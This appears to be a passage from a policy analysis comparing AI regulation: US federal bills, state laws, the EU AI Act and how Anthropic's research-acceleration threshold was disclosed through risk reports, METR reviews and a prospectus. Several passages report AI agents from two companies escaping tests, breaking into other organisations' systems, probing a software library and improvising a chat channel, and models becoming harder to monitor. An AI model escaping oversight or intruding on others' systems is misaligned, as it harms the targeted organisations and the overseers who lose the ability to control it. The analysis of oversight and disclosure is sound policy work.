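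The reviewers would judge whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is better than asking only whether the company followed its own rules, but it could be very permissive. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so a reviewer who only compared expected benefits with expected losses would approve the model. Many people would not accept that risk, especially if the profits went to someone else.

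The developer also chooses and pays its reviewer, which gives reviewers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, and reviewers can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill protects reviewers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary for anyone to take the job, since no small firm could insure itself against a pandemic, but it would also leave victims with little recourse against a careless reviewer.

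If reviewers concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No state or federal law described so far gives officials such a direct way to act on a threshold determination.

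The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export controls for that purpose, as some people suspected they had in June 2026, the developer could challenge the controls in court. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, so the informal pressure on companies might continue.

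Both proposals would fine companies up to $1 million for each ordinary violation and count each day as a separate violation. A company that published a required document 90 days late could owe $90 million. Counting violations daily, which SB 53 does not do, might deter delay more than a much larger maximum fine would.

### What would happen to the state laws

The June draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not laws that apply at or after a model's release. California could therefore argue for keeping the report it requires with each new model, but it would probably lose the summaries of internal risk because they concern models still inside the company.

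The FRONTIER Act instead bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These cover nearly everything in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California could argue that its duties are not "new" because they have been in force since January 2026. The sponsors more likely meant to replace them, since the same clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. SB 53's protections for staff might survive, as they don't clearly fall under any of the three areas.

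States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so a suit like California's against OpenAI could go ahead. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations of the federal disclosure rules. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

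For someone who wants to know about capability thresholds, the FRONTIER Act would on balance improve on the state laws, mainly because outsiders would examine internal models and publish something about them. One significant loss would be that the federal bill bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk only in certain required reports, while SB 53 bans them wherever a company makes them. Under the federal bill, developers may not knowingly mislead readers in their reports on new models. The very largest developers also may not misrepresent or omit anything important, knowingly or not, in the reports they send officials after an outside review. A chief executive could mislead a conference audience about a biological threshold without violating either rule. States also could not add their own disclosure rules if the federal ones proved too weak.

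The bill also lets a developer postpone its public report if it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary. This exception would suit a launch limited to operators of power grids and hospitals, who need time to fix their systems. It could also leave the public uninformed while hundreds of organisations used the model.

### What companies have asked for

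OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, it asked the state to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wanted the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins. The company also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

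A monitoring duty would fix a weakness in the reporting rules, since a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. But OpenAI's proposal concerned safety during development and would not have required the company to tell the public when a model met a threshold.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals by raising the rivals' costs. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. The objection would be much stronger if California extended the new duties to every developer above the compute threshold than if they apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary, whatever OpenAI's motives.

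In his November essay, Dario Amodei calls for federal legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would come fairly close to this for the very largest developers, because its reviewers could ask for internal records and speak to staff. But the reviewers would not necessarily work inside the companies, and an evaluator who has to ask for records may not know which ones exist. Microsoft wants the government itself to test the most advanced models before release, which the bill does not provide for.

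## Reports to a regulator under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand records from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, examine its models and order a model off the European market. These powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters. Detailed reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and the public gets a summary at most. California and New York rely mainly on published documents and keep a few reports confidential.

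### Which models the Act reaches

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this power among the differences from US state bills. If a developer built a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, SB 53 would not cover it, but the Commission could bring it under the AI Act.

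A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but must still notify. The notice may arrive months before release. Officials then know that a powerful model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The risks include biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, as in the American laws, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties took effect in August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview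 of the Code of Practice*.

### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The Act states these duties in a few sentences that don't explain what to put in a report or when to send it. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice completed in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties apply either way. A signatory can point to the code to show that it meets them, while a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Following the code gives a signatory a strong argument that it is obeying the law, but no guarantee. The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company is obeying the law, for formal European standards, so CSET goes a little too far when it says that signing the code brings this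 presumption. To fine a company, the Commission has to show a breach of the Act, not just of the code, although it takes the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the first list of signatories to the code in August 2025. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright. The safety and security chapter contains all of the code's provisions on capability thresholds, so xAI's partial signature covers them in full.

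Much of the chapter was already familiar to these companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents. The bigger change was that a regulator could ask for proof of these practices.

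### What a signatory has to disclose

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) begins with a safety and security framework, which is much like a scaling policy. For each main type of risk, the developer must set "tiers" that serve the same purpose as capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and defined at least partly by what a model can do, and the developer must always include at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must also estimate when its models will pass the next tier, which few companies would volunteer.

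The developer still chooses where the tiers lie, as in California. But the tiers must be measurable, which gives the AI Office grounds to object to vague ones. If a company defined a tier as the point at which attackers become "significantly more likely" to succeed, it would struggle to explain to officials how it measured that.

The AI Office receives the framework unredacted, except where national security law forbids it, within five business days of its adoption. The second document, the model report, is due by the time the developer releases the model. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The full report must contain:

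- the test results, with random samples of what the testers asked and how the model answered;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- any reports by outside evaluators.

Samples of a model's answers can reveal problems that a percentage alone would conceal. If a company reports that its model failed 90% of questions about virology, a specialist who reads the answers may notice that the model got the biology right but put its answers in the wrong format. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, which the Act does not require, but a developer can go without them if it can't find qualified ones or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

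A developer must update the report when it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. For its most capable released models, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as a model that has not changed or one it is about to replace.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers theft of the model's weights. In California, the developer of a released model would have to report such a theft only after someone was hurt. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat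 a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less reluctant to let their clients send one.

The public is entitled to much less than the regulator. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it initially decides whether publication is necessary. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report should describe the results and safeguards in general terms.

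### The Commission's powers

In the first year, developers had duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from its scientific panel until its enforcement powers began. However, the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to raise alerts for the first ten months.

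The Commission can now request documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading answers, so it could punish a false account of a model's abilities before a disaster occurs.

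These fines are much larger than the American ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with about six hours' revenue for a year of missing summaries in California and New York.

Later amendments did not change these powers. A package known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or August 2028 in some cases. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement for general-purpose models would begin on 2 August as planned.

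### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their four duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in Europe, found officials noticeably less lenient than before August.

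By then, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, on 11 September, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

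This is modest but direct evidence about voluntary disclosure. Two of the companies that publish most about safety chose what to give the Commission, which had a specific question and found the information insufficient. In November, the Commission asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

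Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December, no fine, restriction or recall involving a general-purpose model under the Act had become public.

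The investigations could fail because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. Stanciuc's account suggests that the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing once it reached Hugging Face's servers. However, the phrase was probably meant for tests that a company intends to run in the real world.

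If the companies win this argument, the Act will be weakest for models used inside companies, which outsiders know least about. A dangerous model could do harm there for months before the company clearly had a duty to assess its risks.

The duty to report incidents has a similar problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, although California's law did not require a report to the state. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had filed no formal report on two other incidents. In May, its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, which independent researchers revealed in September. In an earlier case, its agents had used a German-language website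 as an improvised chat forum.

OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI may be right that neither case was a "serious incident", since the Act is unclear about how much harm an incident must cause to qualify. But the company makes that judgment first, and if it decides not to report, officials can question the decision only if they hear about the incident from someone else.

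### Anthropic's duties and its own promises

Anthropic is a useful example because it signed the whole code. The table compares what it has promised to publish under its own policy, or publishes by custom, with what it must give the AI Office as a signatory.

| | Published voluntarily | Sent to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Full text, by the day it takes effect | Unredacted framework, with estimates of when models will pass the next tier |
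| A new release | System card | Model report, with samples of test answers |
| Updates | Risk report every three to six months | At least every six months for the most capable released models, with exceptions |
| Unreleased models | Analysis of some, within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations; no model report until release |
| Serious incidents | Case by case | Within 2 to 15 days |

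The AI Office should learn considerably more about a released model than the public does. It can see what Anthropic redacts from its risk reports and compare the raw answers with the company's interpretation. Unlike a reader of a system card, it also has a right to ask follow-up questions.

For unreleased models, Anthropic's own policy goes further than the EU requirement. The model report depends on a release, so Anthropic might never have to produce one for a model it used internally for a year and never sold. Anthropic's policy would require a public analysis in some cases. Anthropic could drop that commitment at any time, but it can't change its obligations under the AI Act.

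The code also contains a version of the promise that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026. A signatory agrees to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so this is much weaker than a firm duty to pause. But it has to give those criteria to a regulator and explain in each model report why the model meets them. An official who found the explanation unconvincing could order an evaluation.

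### Telling officials or telling everyone

The best argument for confidential reports is that they can contain things nobody should publish, such as a list of the laboratory steps that a model explained correctly. Companies also have less reason to withhold commercial details from an official than from a competitor.

The advantage of publication is that thousands of people can look for mistakes, as the Midas Project did when it compared OpenAI's framework with the company's safeguards. Under a confidential system, only the AI Office and the experts it consults could notice such mistakes, so finding them would depend heavily on how good those people are.

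Outsiders can at least check the Office's resources. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office can also call on the scientific panel, whose members sign confidentiality declarations, and on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford who specialises in verifying AI systems.

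Forty people could probably read the reports properly. If 12 developers each sent four model reports a year, and each report took five people three weeks, the work would occupy about 16 people full time. The other 24 would have to handle incidents, investigations and all the testing. They could not repeat many of the developers' experiments, let alone run long laboratory trials with novices.

The most demanding duties in the European system depend on what developers declare about themselves, as an open letter from three research and advocacy groups, described by Uuk, points out. This is the system's main weakness at present. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Without it, the AI Office gets more detail than the public but still relies largely on the company's word. Its whistleblower tool, which lets people who work with AI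 developers report violations securely, may be one of its better checks.

The public has to take the regulator's willingness to enforce the Act on trust, as well as its expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found the Commission's leaders undecided about whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical drawbacks. If officials accepted a doubtful threshold determination to avoid a quarrel with Washington, outsiders would not have the documents to show it. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's own party, has already complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

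The AI Office could reduce this problem by stating, for each released model, which tiers the developer says the model has reached, whether the Office agrees, and whether the Office tested the model itself or relied on the developer's results. Those facts would be of almost no use to a terrorist. Journalists and researchers could see how often the Office disagreed with companies, and could ask why if it never did.

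## One threshold crossing reported through several channels

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress. In November, it told investors that it had met its threshold for such a doubling. The threshold covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed, so the two statements can both be true. METR spent most of the time between them examining Anthropic's internal data, so it is possible to compare what different audiences learned about the same question.

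### The public report in August

Anthropic published its 186-page risk report on 14 August. It assessed the models the company had on 15 July, including two unreleased ones that were more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff heavily used the stronger one, "Model 2", to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic considered it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been in April. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it.

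In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It based this on leading indicators, measures that should reveal a change of pace before new models' benchmark scores do. As Zinner recounts, Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. It was also less confident than before that it was still below the threshold.

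In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His praise assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it, which most readers had no way to check.

### The private version

METR could check this because Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences METR found. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

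METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. If that indicator was even 2% too low, the true figure was above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.3, and a reader would respond very differently to those two numbers.

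METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an "early warning". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. So METR objected less to Anthropic's determination than to how certain it looked in public. The public did not learn for 83 days that the call had been so close.

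The words "just below two" probably would not have helped a competitor build a better model. They might have led one to hurry, as in Ding's model of safety warnings, but Anthropic was already saying publicly that AI was speeding up its research.

On 20 October, METR had published a separate review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. When METR reviewed the section on automated research, it had a great deal of other internal data to compare with the report.

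### Other clues before November

In September, Anthropic also published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced three measures: the share of its AI research done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These help explain a change of pace, but none directly measures how fast the models are improving.

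The system cards came closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 times in the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. A diligent reader could therefore have guessed that Anthropic was approaching its threshold. But few people read system cards that closely, and informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

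### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's second document of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was much broader than its review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

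This was more access than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic gave it for them. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which non-public information METR could publish.

The main published evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, a pace of almost two years of earlier progress per year.

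The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied the assumptions about difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A relatively slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

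The benchmarks alone therefore can't establish whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress. Most of METR's team nevertheless concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They relied partly on evidence they could not publish, and it is unclear how far the result applies to work without clear right answers.

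Mowshowitz argues that data from public models alone could be explained as a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in the trend. Newer, unreleased internal models made a lasting change look more likely. Outsiders could not have discovered this through testing because they did not have those models.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, at a rough guess 80%.

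The interviews partly explain how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to prepare, and that AI now let them test many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

In informal Slack polls, employees voted with emoji and estimated, on average, that the best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate also seems hard to reconcile with a company improving its models only twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the two figures may be compatible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

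Cotra argues that if computation keeps growing at its usual rate, research methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so extra labour gives diminishing returns. In a simple model where labour and computation for experiments matter equally, making methods improve 3 times as fast takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much labour. A range of 2 to 3 times gives 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about 10 times as much labour. This is close to the 12 in the polls, but both figures are rough, so the match could be luck.

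Cotra compared Anthropic's current pace with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold. But Anthropic's policy also requires progress to be twice what the company would expect without AI, and METR's central figures do not quite meet that test. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors caused the remaining 0.18. Without AI, the pace would therefore have been 1.18, and the actual pace is only about 1.6 times that. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI.

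This calculation shows that someone could accept METR's headline estimate of "about twice as fast" and still reasonably dispute whether Anthropic had observed the doubling that its policy sets as the threshold. It shouldn't decide that question, because the 80% is a subjective guess and METR's range for the acceleration is wide.

### The missing evidence

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The redactions removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, its analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The public can't check what is perhaps METR's most worrying conclusion, that there is no obvious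 bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions left outsiders less able to check METR's work, but argued that the missing material was commercially sensitive and might help competitors work faster.

This is a fairly good reason to withhold a description of which research methods work, particularly in a report about the danger of AI progress accelerating. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same secrecy protects its lead. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR also said that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very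 uncertain about how to combine it.

Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the full evidence without Anthropic's permission, and competitors would not necessarily see it. Lawmakers would need expert help to interpret the evidence, because METR's own staff did not all agree.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked. A company doing this in the United States must file a prospectus that describes the important risks to its business, and correct it if its circumstances change. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October and amended it twice in the next 15 days.

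In the October version, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on internal estimates and expectations for future models, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, highlighted Anthropic's statement that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. Anthropic also said it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

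METR published its findings three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to its observations of current ones. It also removed the sentence saying that it had not designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the company's safety publications could easily have missed the news.

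In Claude Mythos 5.2's system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff, which would be one way to meet the threshold. That judgment is compatible with the November determination, which rested on the other way, a doubling in the rate of progress. A company could expect its next few models to arrive, or improve, twice as fast as usual even if its current model can't replace any of its senior researchers. Anthropic called its assessment of Mythos 5.2 uncertain and planned to publish more soon on trends in acceleration.

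Forecasts are a sensible basis for an early warning, since benchmark scores can confirm a faster pace only after the research is done. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". But forecasts are harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

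A prospectus also gives a company different incentives from a risk report. Investors can sue over a misleading omission, so lawyers tend to advise including a warning when in doubt. A company may also not mind investors hearing that its research is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as presenting AI that improves AI as central to the business plan, with a risk that Anthropic would lose to rivals without it. In a risk report, the same finding brings extra safety work and criticism. These incentives could make Anthropic more willing to declare a threshold met in a prospectus than in a risk report, although new evidence or forecasts could equally explain the change since August.

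### What meeting the threshold required

Meeting the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. As Zinner describes, the company's policy for this stage includes a plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human staff and AI systems. The plan addresses a risk that Anthropic also described to investors, of losing track of parts of its own research as Claude does more of the work.

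Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks for unintended goals in its models. The checks would include trying to provoke bad behaviour and studying the models' internal workings. Anthropic also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways past the safeguards on its public models than the combined participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find such weaknesses. This last goal is unusually easy to check, because Anthropic could compare how many serious flaws each group found in the same period.

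The stricter measures are only recommendations for the whole industry. On the day the company declared the threshold met, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic's rules require an external review of a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a model that crosses this threshold, and the company's conditional promises to delay development also refer to such a model. In November, however, Anthropic concluded that its newest released model did not cross the threshold, and it based its determination on models that did not yet exist. Read literally, some of the policy's strongest provisions might not apply until one of those models arrives. Anthropic could apply them anyway, and it had already invited METR to review the August report without being required to.

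Anthropic's next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027. The perplexity figures Jared Kaplan published on 4 December give outsiders another series of numbers on Anthropic's progress, but they can't show how much of it came from AI.

### What each channel added

| Channel | Audience | Claim | Evidence shown | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public risk report, 14 August | Everyone | Less than a doubling | Summary of leading indicators | Embarrassment; possibly a fine in California |
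| Private risk report | METR and at least 200 employees | Just below two, plausibly above | The figures behind the summary | None in the policy |
| Amended prospectus, 2 November | Investors | Threshold may be met imminently | No forecasts | Investor lawsuits; action by the securities regulator |
| METR's two documents, 5 November | Everyone | About twice as fast; threshold plausibly crossed by July | Benchmark trends, but little of the best evidence | Damage to METR's reputation |
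| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | Everyone | This model has not met the threshold | Results for one model | As for the public risk report |
| Amended prospectus, 10 November | Investors | Threshold met, based on expectations | No forecasts | As for 2 November |

The prospectus was subject to the most serious legal penalties but contained the least evidence. METR's documents contained the most evidence of any public source, but METR risked only its reputation. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to the risk report and the system card. A prosecutor would first have to argue that a figure for research speed is a statement about catastrophic risk, and then show that it falls outside the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect the "less than two" figure.

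Without Anthropic's voluntary policy, the company would have had no threshold to meet, and investors might have read only that AI was speeding up its research. Without METR, the public would not have known that the August estimate was so close to two, and would have had much less reason to believe the November determination. Without the prospectus, the determination might have stayed inside the company until the next risk report, perhaps three months later. The system card added less, but it prevented the misunderstanding that Mythos 5.2 could already replace Anthropic's researchers.

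The laws written specifically for AI added nothing the public could see. Anthropic may have reported the acceleration to California in its confidential summaries of internal risk, or to the EU's AI Office in its estimates of when its models would pass the next tier, but only officials would know whether it did.

### An unusually open company

Very little of this would happen automatically at another company. Anthropic had a threshold for the speed of research, invited METR in, and happened to be selling shares within weeks of meeting the threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks come from the companies themselves. OpenAI has also let in outside assessors, but their announced work does not include assessing how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research.

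METR's numbers don't apply to other companies either. A competitor might have a lower rate of acceleration because its models are less useful for research, or a higher one because it has more computing power for experiments. If it kept its best models internal and published system cards only for weaker ones, outsiders might see a steady trend in either case.

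## Whether voluntary policies can replace regulation

Since the public learned about Anthropic's threshold without help from any law written specifically for AI, someone could reasonably conclude that voluntary policies already do the job better than regulation would. But that depends on what the job is. A policy might replace a law in any of three senses:

- It gives outsiders the same information.
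- It secures the same conduct, such as strong filters before a release.
- It covers the same companies.

Anthropic discloses more to the public in its risk reports than California's law requires. But Anthropic can weaken a safeguard that a law could have made compulsory, and its voluntary policy does not bind a competitor that publishes nothing.

Under voluntary policies, even the information a government receives depends on the company's consent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says voluntary government briefings may be informal and shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share. A company may therefore choose not to share an alarming finding.

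### Who thinks they can

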